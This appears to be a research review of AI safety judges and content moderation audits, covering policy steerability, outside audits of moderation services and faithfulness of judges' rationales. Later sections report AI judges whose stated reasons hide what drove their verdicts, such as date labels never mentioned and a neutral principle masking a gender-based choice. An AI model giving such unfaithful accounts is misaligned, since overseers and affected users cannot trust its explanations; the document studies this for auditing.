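|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 75% → 73% | 70% → 64% | 19% → 18% |
| GPT-4o | 68% → 63% | 46% → 39% | 10% → 13% |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 67% → 67% | 51% → 44% | 17% → 10% |
| InternVL3 (14B) | 63% → 58% | 32% → 21% | 7% → 5% |

Accuracy on the pairs ranged from 57.9% for InternVL3 (14B) to 73.0% for Gemma 3 (4B), compared with 50% for guessing. The most common error was classifying both images as safe. GPT-4o flagged only 39% of the unsafe images, so it can't have classified both images correctly in more than 39% of the pairs.

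Helbling and colleagues report that the pairs are consistently harder than ordinary images, by about 5 points of accuracy, but the average drop across the eight models in their results is closer to 3 points. The edits can't explain most of this drop. Nobody had edited the unsafe images in the pairs, yet every judge flagged a smaller share of them than of ordinary unsafe images. Only GPT-4o flagged noticeably more of the edited safe images than of ordinary safe ones. The most likely explanation is that the unsafe images in the pairs were already harder to classify, because the process kept only images with a violation that the editor could remove. Such a violation is often a single object or gesture, which a judge can easily overlook.

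The pairs are therefore good evidence that these models miss small violations, but weaker evidence that near-identical images confuse them. The second claim does have some support, because LLaVA 1.5 was more likely to get a pair wrong when its image encoder represented the two images as very similar.

Edited images cover only part of what moderators see. In this study, 72% of the edits failed the automatic check and people rejected 23% of the rest, so only about one in five passed both. Most of these came from images with one clear violation in one place. A picture that demeans a group through the roles of several people may have no single element an editor could remove. Every edit also turned an unsafe image into a safe one, and the edited copies may contain small traces of editing that ordinary photographs lack.

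### New facts and new rules

Judges must also handle changes in language and policy. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested ten general-purpose models and three guard models on both. They measured how often a judge changed its verdict when given extra information (context-sensitivity) and when given a different policy (steerability).

The first test used 194 English messages that contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ends. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, while an irrelevant explanation made little difference. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on a second set of 779 messages in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, perhaps because the judges had already learned most of the terms. So judges can use new facts, at least when they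 haven't already learned a meaning for the term.

The models were much worse at using new rules. The standard policy treated a message as unsafe if it promoted or encouraged harm in areas such as self-harm, sexual content or hate, and treated neutral information as safe. Alloula and colleagues wrote two alternatives. One made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of the listed topics unsafe, even a question about where to find help.

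On the multilingual messages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed under the alternative policies, but only about 5% did, so at least two thirds of the necessary changes were missing. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, accuracy under the standard policy changed by no more than about 0.02. The judges had apparently been applying standards learned in training that happened to resemble the written policy.

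To check whether the judges could follow instructions of this kind at all, the researchers used a policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it to texts about sports with more than 95% accuracy. But on harmful messages that didn't mention sports, the Claude models, the small model Tiny Aya and the guard model Nemotron still wrongly called 15% to 45% unsafe under the same policy. Developers may have intended this resistance, since it stops users from overriding a judge's standards, but it is a problem for an operator whose policy differs from those standards.

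Judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often when the prompt asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "unsafe" or "safe". But this measure, steerability, includes both correct and incorrect changes. The table shows the average balanced accuracy on the multilingual set.

| Policy | Messages, safe/unsafe | Messages, 1/2 | With replies, safe/unsafe | With replies, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
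| Standard | 67% | 68% | 73% | 71% |
| Self-harm allowed, sexual content banned | 58% | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Any mention banned | 54% | 56% | 68% | 49% |

Neutral labels helped a lot in one case and reduced accuracy to the level of guessing in another. Across all datasets, they raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons under the alternative policies. They are worth trying only if the results are checked against human labels.

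GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability was not reliably related to accuracy under the standard policy, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown this difference. The judges had to answer without explaining, and some might follow unusual rules better if they could work through them first.

### A change that judges did follow

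*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that judges responded much more strongly to a simpler change. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, between 32% and 71% of the verdicts on AI agents' behaviour changed, depending on the judge. Of the 516 verdicts that changed across five judges, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should.

This doesn't contradict the results of Alloula and colleagues. A general instruction to be more lenient requires a judge to move its threshold, while a policy that allows self-harm content and bans all sexual content requires it to reorder its priorities. It is also easier for a judge to move in the right direction than to change the right verdicts. The human labels differed between strict and lenient standards for half of the pool from which the items came. If the test sample had the same mix, about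 half of the verdicts should have changed, so DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have changed too many (71%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 too few (32%).

Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning changed at most 10.4% of verdicts beyond the rate in plain re-runs, far less than switching from a strict policy to a lenient one. With GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge tested, such rewrites caused no extra changes on average. These results don't support the study's conclusion that judges respond about equally to real and meaningless changes in a policy. Even so, a few percent of verdicts that depend on the wording can matter to the people affected.

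### Five policies for the same images

The image benchmark SafeEditBench makes larger changes to the rules. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label 62 pairs of images under five policies written by Gemini. Each pair contains an unsafe image and a safe, edited version of it. Policy 1 forbids little beyond targeted threats, calls for violence and impersonation, and none of the images break it. Policies 3 and 4 are close to common standards. Policy 5 forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the images break it.

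The table gives accuracy for policy 1 and F1 for the others, in percent.

| Judge | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piao and colleagues' own model | 54 | 23 | 36 | 73 | 66 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 | 49 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49 | 17 | 32 | 66 | 65 | 44 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 15 | 28 | 68 | 73 | 41 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 45 | 6 | 14 | 37 | 51 | 28 |
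| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 23 |

The researchers' own model, trained on edited images, scored highest at 49.4, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored less than a point lower. The test had so few images that this difference means little. Both models did better than the established guard models, including LlavaGuard, whose developers had trained it to respond to changes in policy.

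Some of the scores reflect a judge's tendency to give the same answer more than its ability to follow rules. Llama Guard had a perfect score under policy 1 and zeros elsewhere, which is what one would expect from a judge that calls nearly everything safe. GLM-4V-9B flagged every image under policy 1. Under policy 5, a judge that flagged every image would have an F1 of 74, higher than that of any judge in the table.

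Scores under the permissive policies are also low partly because violations are rare, which lowers F1. Policy 1 gives the clearest evidence, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged more than half of the images even though none broke the policy.

Training a judge on one policy can make it worse at applying others. After Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on policy 1 with ordinary supervised training, it called every image safe under all five policies. After the same training on policy 5, its F1 on that policy rose from 70 to 84, but its accuracy under policy 1 fell from 47 to 41. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of having the model imitate given answers, changed its behaviour much less in both cases.

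### Predicting verdicts from a published policy

Publishing a policy lets outsiders debate the rules, but it doesn't by itself let them predict the verdicts. Suppose an operator adopts an unusual policy that changes the correct verdict on 150 of 1,000 posts. If the judge changes only 50 verdicts, as Alloula and colleagues' results suggest it might, someone who predicts verdicts from the written policy will be wrong about at least 100 posts. Predictions will be more accurate where the policy matches common standards, but the judge might have given the same verdicts there without any policy.

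The problem is most serious for rules that protect a particular use of language. For example, an operator might publish a rule that allows members of a group to use reclaimed slurs about themselves. A judge that has learned to treat these words as hateful could keep flagging them, and users who followed the rule would lose their posts.

The public version of a policy may also differ from the text in the judge's prompt. Even if both mean the same thing, some judges will give different verdicts under the two wordings.

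An operator can make verdicts more predictable by publishing test results with the policy. For each rule that departs from common standards, the test should include pairs of items, one just inside the rule and one just outside it. The judge should classify each item twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. The operator can then report how many verdicts should have changed, how many did, and how many of those changes were correct.

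## Audits of deployed moderation systems from outside

Operators rarely publish tests of their moderation systems, so outsiders have to run their own. They can send test messages to a service, study decisions that a platform makes public, or use legal rights of access. They have found that deployed systems often miss hate speech that contains no slurs and flag harmless speech about minorities. Outsiders find it much harder to work out why a system made a decision or what it will do next month.

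### Five commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five moderation APIs between March and August 2024, using four sets of human-labeled English texts. The table shows the results for two of these sets: Civil Comments, which contains long and mostly explicit reader comments, and SBIC, a collection of real posts that focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

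| Service | Harmless flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful missed, Civil Comments | Harmless flagged, SBIC | Hateful missed, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

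All five services missed a larger share of the hateful texts in SBIC. Google's service missed few hateful texts, but only because it flagged so many texts overall. In ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, though 200 of the 400 were harmless.

Moderation systems can perform much worse on other texts than in their providers' own tests. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The auditors measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

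The error rates also depend on the auditors' choices. Each service returns scores for several categories, and the team used the highest relevant one. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.83. A customer with a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. The audit's miss rate of 33.2% for OpenAI on ToxiGen seems wrong, because the accuracy and false-alarm rate in the same row imply about 54%.

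To find out what caused the errors, Hartmann and colleagues masked words in misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Words such as "gay" and "jews" raised the hate scores of harmless texts, while "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful ones. Two of the researchers then read a sample of about 2,000 errors. Among the texts labeled hateful that a service had missed, they judged 7% to 12% not hateful, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 12% to 18%, so some of the measured errors come from incorrect labels.

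These results describe the services as they were in 2024. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on March 15, 2027, and offers Azure AI Content Safety as the replacement. OpenAI has released a newer moderation model, dated September 2024. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* lists three features that closed to new customers in April 2026, but toxicity detection is not one of them. Anyone choosing a service now would need to repeat the tests on the current versions.

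### A Twitch filter that reacts to slurs

A platform's own filter is harder to test than a commercial API, because the auditor has to behave like a user. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, which holds back chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. The researchers set up streams that only they could see. One bot posted messages, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices about blocked messages. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, with every discrimination filter at its strictest setting.

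AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. It also blocked 16% of the harmless ones, so its Youden's J was only 0.06. On DynaHate, a set designed to fool hate speech detectors, it blocked 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the harmless ones. On the two sets of implicit hate, it caught 6% and 7% of the hateful messages.

AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hate. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, and AutoMod then blocked all 110. They also had GPT-4o write educational or empowering messages using 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a medium one, although Twitch's guidelines allow empowering uses of such terms when the intent is clear. For messages like these, a list of sensitive words would predict AutoMod's decisions better than Twitch's written policy does.

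AutoMod was also very consistent, but its validity was low. When the team sent 100 hateful messages, it blocked 35, and it blocked the same 35 when the team put harmless messages between the hateful ones.

We can't infer from the 22% how much of the hate on Twitch gets through, because three of the four datasets consist of implicit hate or texts written to fool detectors. Real chat may contain more slurs, which AutoMod catches. However, AutoMod caught only 19% of the hateful posts in SBIC, even though the team counted only posts that all the annotators had found offensive.

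### Bluesky's public labels

For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.7 million labels that the social network Bluesky had applied to posts in 2025. They didn't need test accounts because Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels. Members of the team then reviewed 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random posts. They judged 83.7% of the labelled posts to be harmful (precision 0.84). In the random sample they found 27 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labelled six (recall 0.22).

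The precision figure gives equal weight to nine labels that Bluesky uses at very different rates. If each label counts in proportion to its use, precision rises to about 0.95, mainly because 7.4 million of the labels were for pornography and the annotators agreed with all 111 of those they checked. Precision was only 0.67 for "intolerant", Bluesky's label for discrimination against protected groups. Most of the "intolerant" posts were replies, which the annotators read without the rest of the conversation, so some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes.

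Because the recall figure is based on only 27 harmful posts, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. The figure also combines automated and staff moderation. Bluesky caught six of the ten posts that called for a label it normally applies automatically, such as "porn", and none of the 17 that called for a label its staff normally apply.

The delays show the same division. The median time between a post and its label was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 13 days for "intolerant". Bluesky's transparency report confirms that people apply the "intolerant" label. For discrimination, the audit therefore mostly measured how often a post reached a moderator, and it provides little evidence of how well an AI judge recognizes discrimination.

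Twitch and Bluesky both have a recall of 22%, by coincidence. Twitch's figure is for hateful test messages sent to an automatic filter, while Bluesky's is for all kinds of harm in a random sample of real posts, with people making many of the decisions.

### When services disagree

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared how seven systems classified the same hate speech. They tested Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They built each sentence from "all" or "some", the name of a group and a hateful phrase, and some also encouraged hostility or harm.

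The systems differed widely in what they classified as hate speech. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to classify a sentence as hate speech, while GPT-4o and Perspective were more measured. The systems agreed more about statements on race, gender and sexual orientation than about those on education, interests or class. PsyPost describes a hateful sentence about Christians that one system scored very high and another much lower.

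Some of this disagreement may come from different policies. Many definitions of hate speech protect race but not level of education, so a service that doesn't flag an insult to people without degrees may be following its rules. That explanation works less well for insults to Christians, because most definitions include religion. The scores are also hard to compare, since one service may flag text that scores 0.6 while another does not.

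If two services are supposed to apply the same definition, their error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. For example, if they give opposite verdicts on 30% of texts, one of them must be wrong about each of those texts, so their error rates total at least 30%. The comparison can't show which one is wrong, and it doesn't detect errors they share.

Equally accurate classifiers can also disagree about individual posts, a problem researchers call predictive multiplicity. If two classifiers each label 900 of 1,000 posts correctly, they can disagree on as many as 200. If their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 180. The operator can't use accuracy to choose between them, yet the choice decides what happens to those 180 posts.

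*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that arbitrary moderation decisions can depend on a post's topic and can correlate with socio-demographic factors, so some groups may face more of them than others. Even an exact accuracy figure therefore does little to help an auditor predict the decision on a disputed post.

### What an outsider cannot see

A deployed system is usually more than one model. On Bluesky, a commercial service called Hive scores each image for about a hundred visual features, and Bluesky's own rules turn some of these scores into labels. For example, a self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the self-harm label. Bluesky has published the code for these rules, so Singh and colleagues could run images through Hive and apply the rules themselves.

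They used this to study 36 harmful images that Bluesky had missed. In 22 cases, Hive had scored a relevant feature at 0.55 or higher, but below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, Hive had given high scores only to features that Bluesky's rules ignore. An outsider without the code would see only unlabelled images and couldn't tell the two groups apart. Bluesky could catch the 22 by lowering its thresholds, but would need new rules to catch the 14.

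Most operators don't publish such code. On Twitch, some test messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's list of blocked messages. Most of these messages contained slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that a separate, undocumented filter removed them. An auditor who doesn't notice such a filter will misjudge what the documented filter does.

A system may also ignore part of the input. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text and that its documentation didn't mention this. Two long posts could therefore get the same score even if only one ended with a threat. An auditor could discover the limit by moving the threat to the beginning of the post and comparing the scores, but would first have to suspect that there was a limit.

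Operators also restrict how much anyone can test. Perspective normally allowed one query per second, so a million queries took almost 12 days. Twitch repeatedly banned the auditors' bots, probably because its fraud protections had detected them, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts.

### What an error-free test shows

Suppose an auditor sends a service 3,000 randomly chosen posts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest error rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

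p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

An auditor who finds no errors in a random sample of 3,000 items can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked. On a platform with ten million daily posts, an error rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 wrong decisions a day.

The result holds only for posts drawn in the same way. If 1% of the posts contain reclaimed slurs, the sample includes about 30 of them. If the service classifies all 30 correctly, the auditor can conclude only that its error rate on such posts is below about 10%. The same limit applies to sensitivity. If 1% of the posts are hateful, a service could miss nearly one in ten of them and still have a reasonable chance of passing the test. An auditor who cares about these cases has to collect more of them deliberately and report their error rate separately.

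*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) compares a classifier's error rates between languages. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt a published research classifier for TikTok clips, which is not TikTok's own system, and tested it on 790 clips. The smallest group, clips whose language the software couldn't identify, had only 12 harmless clips. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of these 12 (17%), compared with 4 of 46 harmless English clips (9%). With so few clips, the difference could easily be due to chance.

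They did find a significant difference at an earlier stage. The classifier processes only the first 64 word pieces of the speech and on-screen text in a clip, and this limit cut off more of the Vietnamese clips than of the English ones. This test was more sensitive because it could use every clip, including the harmful ones. The result shows only that the classifier processed less of the Vietnamese text, not that it therefore made more mistakes. An auditor would need records from inside a deployed system to find this kind of problem.

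### Detecting a silent update

An audit can go out of date without anyone outside knowing. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores Perspective gave about 100,000 prompts before September 2020 with the scores it gave the same prompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, as about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way.

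Such changes can affect other research. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to rank 37 language models by how much toxic text they produced. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, with the benchmark only about six months old, the results of 13 models changed and one model moved from 35th to 23rd. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and nobody will be able to rescore their texts after the shutdown. The team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but these don't show how the service would have scored any others.

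To detect an update, an auditor can keep a fixed set of items and resubmit it regularly. Suppose a service flags 100 of 1,000 items in January. In February it flags 30 items that it passed before and passes 10 that it flagged before. The flag rate has risen only from 10% to 12%. McNemar's test ignores the 960 items with unchanged verdicts and compares the two kinds of change:

statistic = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

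If the service had not changed, random variation would move items in either direction equally often, so the 40 changes should split roughly evenly. A statistic above 3.84 would then occur about 5% of the time, and one of 10 or more only about 0.16% of the time, so a statistic that high is good evidence that the service changed. If the auditor had used a new random sample each month, a rise from 10% to 12% would not have been significant, because the difference could have come from the choice of items. For the Perspective prompts, the statistic is more than 9,000.

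The test can miss an update that changes many verdicts in both directions. For example, an operator might replace a classifier with an equally accurate one that flags 90 items the old one passed and passes 90 it flagged. The statistic would be 0, although 180 verdicts had changed. To catch this, the auditor should also submit the set twice on the same day. If five verdicts normally change between such runs, 180 changes are too many to be random variation.

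Regular testing also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests every month at the 5% cut-off has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the service never changes. A stricter cut-off solves this, and the result in the example remains significant after a standard correction for 12 tests.

A significant result shows that the service changed, but not whether it improved. To find out, people only need to label the 40 items whose verdicts changed, because the other 960 verdicts stayed the same. If most of the 30 new flags are correct, for example, the service has probably become more accurate on this set. The auditor should keep the set private, because a provider with access to the items could train its model on them.

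### Getting by with fewer queries

Auditors can choose their queries more carefully if they face query limits or want to repeat a test often. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring how much a system's AUC differs between two groups, such as comments about a minority and comments about the majority.

The auditor starts with a pool of labelled texts and submits a few of them to the moderation system. The method then trains two small language models to roughly reproduce the scores received so far, one while making the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these two values. The auditor next submits the texts on which the two models disagree most, because those scores will narrow the range fastest, and repeats the process until the range is small enough.

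In a test on Civil Comments, the method needed 144 queries to bring the average error in the estimated gap below 0.02, while random sampling from each group needed 5,956. But the researchers had built the audited classifier to have a very large gap, about 0.14. The reduction was smaller in a more realistic test, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged people's professions from short biographies. The method needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. The true gaps in that test were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself. With a looser target of 0.05, the method needed 148 queries and random sampling needed 212.

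The method reduces queries but not human work, because the texts in the pool need a correct label and a group. The pool held about 50,000 texts in both tests. At one query per second, even 5,956 queries take less than two hours, so labeling is likely to be most of the work in a single audit. The method is more useful for repeated audits of the same service, where the auditor can reuse the labels. The texts it selects aren't a random sample, so the auditor can't use them directly to estimate how often the service flags ordinary posts.

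### Imitating a system's decisions

An auditor with enough examples of a system's decisions can also train a surrogate, a model that imitates those decisions, then query the surrogate without limits and study how it works. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained several surrogates on English-language Twitter posts from 2011 to 2020 that were blocked in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. The surrogates predicted in which of these countries a post was blocked.

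The best surrogates reached an F1 of about 0.93, but only about 0.86 for India and Russia, probably because far fewer examples came from these countries. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained on the decisions, was right only about 53% of the time. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the gap is large enough to show that the blocking followed patterns that a model could learn from examples and couldn't infer from general knowledge.

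Yadav and colleagues then calculated which words most influenced a surrogate's predictions, and asked language models to explain why a post might have been blocked. Human reviewers assessed these explanations. Both methods can suggest what to investigate, but neither shows why a post was blocked. The first identifies only the words that influence the surrogate, and a language model can write a convincing reason for a decision made on other grounds.

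A government might demand that Twitter block an entire account. A surrogate model trained to imitate the blocking decisions could learn to recognize the account's usual topics and correctly predict that its posts are blocked, even the harmless ones. The topics would then seem to be the reason for the blocking, when the actual reason was the government's demand. Predictive multiplicity makes the reason even harder to identify, because two surrogates can imitate the decisions equally well while relying on different words.

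As with any judge, raw agreement is a poor measure of a surrogate when removals are rare, so an auditor should check agreement separately for removed and remaining posts. The auditor should also check agreement on posts from after the training period, because rules and topics change.

The team auditing Bluesky could copy the published rules instead of guessing them, which gave it a better starting point. Its copy flagged 311 of 336 images that Bluesky had labelled (92.6%), but also 47 of 336 similar images that Bluesky had not labelled, so it matched Bluesky on 89% of all the images. The mismatches may come from a different version of Hive or from changes to the rules since Bluesky published them in 2024, so even with the code, an outsider can't be sure of reproducing the current system.

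### What EU law gives auditors

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives auditors some access they can't get by sending queries. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues explain in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) that these companies must assess risks every year, such as the spread of illegal content, and the role their moderation systems play in those risks. They must also undergo independent audits, which firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte carry out.

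The auditors have to describe their tests, justify the size and type of their samples, and reach a "reasonable level of assurance". Under the rules, they have a lot of freedom in how they do this. Two audits could therefore reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence, and a reader would have to check the samples to see which errors each audit could have detected.

The choice of sample is especially important for measuring missed content. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish samples taken before moderation from those taken afterwards. If users upload 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 700, an auditor who samples what remains online can measure how much hate users still see, but can't tell that the platform removed 70% of it. For that, the auditor also needs the removed posts, which public interfaces normally leave out.

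Article 40 of the Act also lets vetted outside researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. This data could include removed posts and moderation decisions, but the right to request it doesn't by itself include permission to post test messages. The Twitch auditors broke the site's terms of service by posting hateful content, even though nobody outside the team could see it. They relied on an American court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, which they say protects such research.

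The law also leaves a gap when a platform uses another company's classifier. As Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues point out, Google, as a very large platform, has to give researchers access to data, but Jigsaw had no such duty for Perspective. An audit of a large platform can test how its moderation works as a whole, including any outside classifier. But researchers have no equivalent right to get the classifier's training data or update history from its supplier, even if many platforms depend on it.

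The strictest rules do not apply to smaller platforms. Bluesky has about 40 million users worldwide, so it is below the threshold of 45 million users in the EU. Neither Bluesky nor its supplier, Hive, has to provide the access that Article 40 requires of the largest platforms. The researchers could audit Bluesky only because it had chosen to publish its labels and code.

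## Stated reasons, checklists and records as means of audit

Outsiders who can't see a system's code or logs can sometimes read the reasons it gives for its verdicts. A rationale is plausible if it sounds like a good reason for the verdict, and faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. For example, a system might flag a cartoon because of a slur in the caption but give the caricatured faces as the reason. If the faces are demeaning, the rationale is plausible but unfaithful. Anyone relying on it would wrongly expect the system to flag the same cartoon without the caption.

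*ConsisGuard* (2026) uses a model to score how well a rationale supports its verdict, from 1 to 10. The lowest scores go to outright contradictions, such as reasoning that finds a text harmless followed by a verdict of "harmful". This check can find defective rationales, but it can't establish that a rationale is faithful, and the one about the cartoon would score well. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the input and see how the model's output changes.

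### Hidden cues

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose the better of two texts, each with an added label such as the year of writing. They then swapped the labels without changing the texts. The table shows, for five of the judges, how many percentage points more often they chose the first text when it was labelled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the labels were swapped. It also shows how often the rationales mentioned the date. Each test used 100 pairs.

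| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Date mentioned | Shift, stories | Date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

A shift of 30 points means that swapping the labels changed the verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs, yet GPT-4o's rationales never mentioned the date. The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date either. *The Silent Judge* by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), an earlier test of two judges, also found no mention of any label in the rationales, which instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

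A judge could legitimately prefer a factual answer with a newer date, since it may be more up to date, but a faithful rationale would then mention the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it, yet their verdicts shifted about as much as those of the judges that didn't, so a rationale can reveal a bias without reducing it.

Writing down the evidence before the verdict may make a model less dependent on labels when it judges texts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare summaries that were falsely labelled as to who or what had written them, and then showed the models the correct labels. Models that gave a verdict with a brief reason changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. When they first wrote notes with quotations and then scored the summaries from those notes alone, they changed it in only 5% to 22%. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness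 and other criteria made almost no difference. The study gives no confidence intervals, and a more stable verdict does not prove that the notes produced it.

### Changing what the rationale cites

An auditor with black-box access can also test a rationale by changing the feature it cites. If the rationale for flagging a post cites a slur, the auditor removes the slur and resubmits the post. If the judge now passes the post, the slur affected the verdict. If the judge still flags it, the rationale may be unfaithful, or the post may contain a second violation that is enough by itself.

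Each version needs to be run several times, because some verdicts change by chance. In *Would this change your answer?*, a study of unexpected behaviour in language models, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran each version 30 times. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". This is strong evidence that the names caused the error.

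Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether access to a model's internals could replace such experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that describe the model's internal activity did not improve Claude's predictions over reading the transcript alone. For now, the main benefit of having a judge's weights may be that an auditor can keep running the same model.

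Changing one feature of a case can also expose a discriminatory criterion behind a neutral stated reason. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Each answer came from a single run, so chance could explain one such reversal, but the stated principle can't explain both choices.

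### Predicting the next verdict

A faithful rationale should also help people predict what the judge will do with similar items. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, someone predicts the model's answer from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original answer and explanation and predict the answer to a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is more useful for an audit, because in forward simulation the explanation can easily reveal the answer.

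Mayne and colleagues ran the counterfactual version on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted each answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained useful information. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

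These results are the best evidence for trusting rationales, but they don't apply directly to moderation. Most of the questions involved predicting something from a short profile, such as whether a patient had diabetes. The average gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, which are probably closer to judgements about discrimination.

Most of the explanations' benefit also had little to do with self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Across the five families, the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. They see the remaining difference as evidence that models have some self-knowledge that other models lack. That may be right, but an auditor could get most of the benefit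 by asking a different model to explain the verdict.

### The criterion a judge professes

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful as a statement of the criterion the judge is supposedly applying. Wang and Song used rationales this way when they compared the reasons given for verdicts on identical statements about women and other groups. A rationale that cites a rule that isn't in the policy is a problem for the operator, because either the judge is applying the wrong rule or users are getting a false account of the decision.

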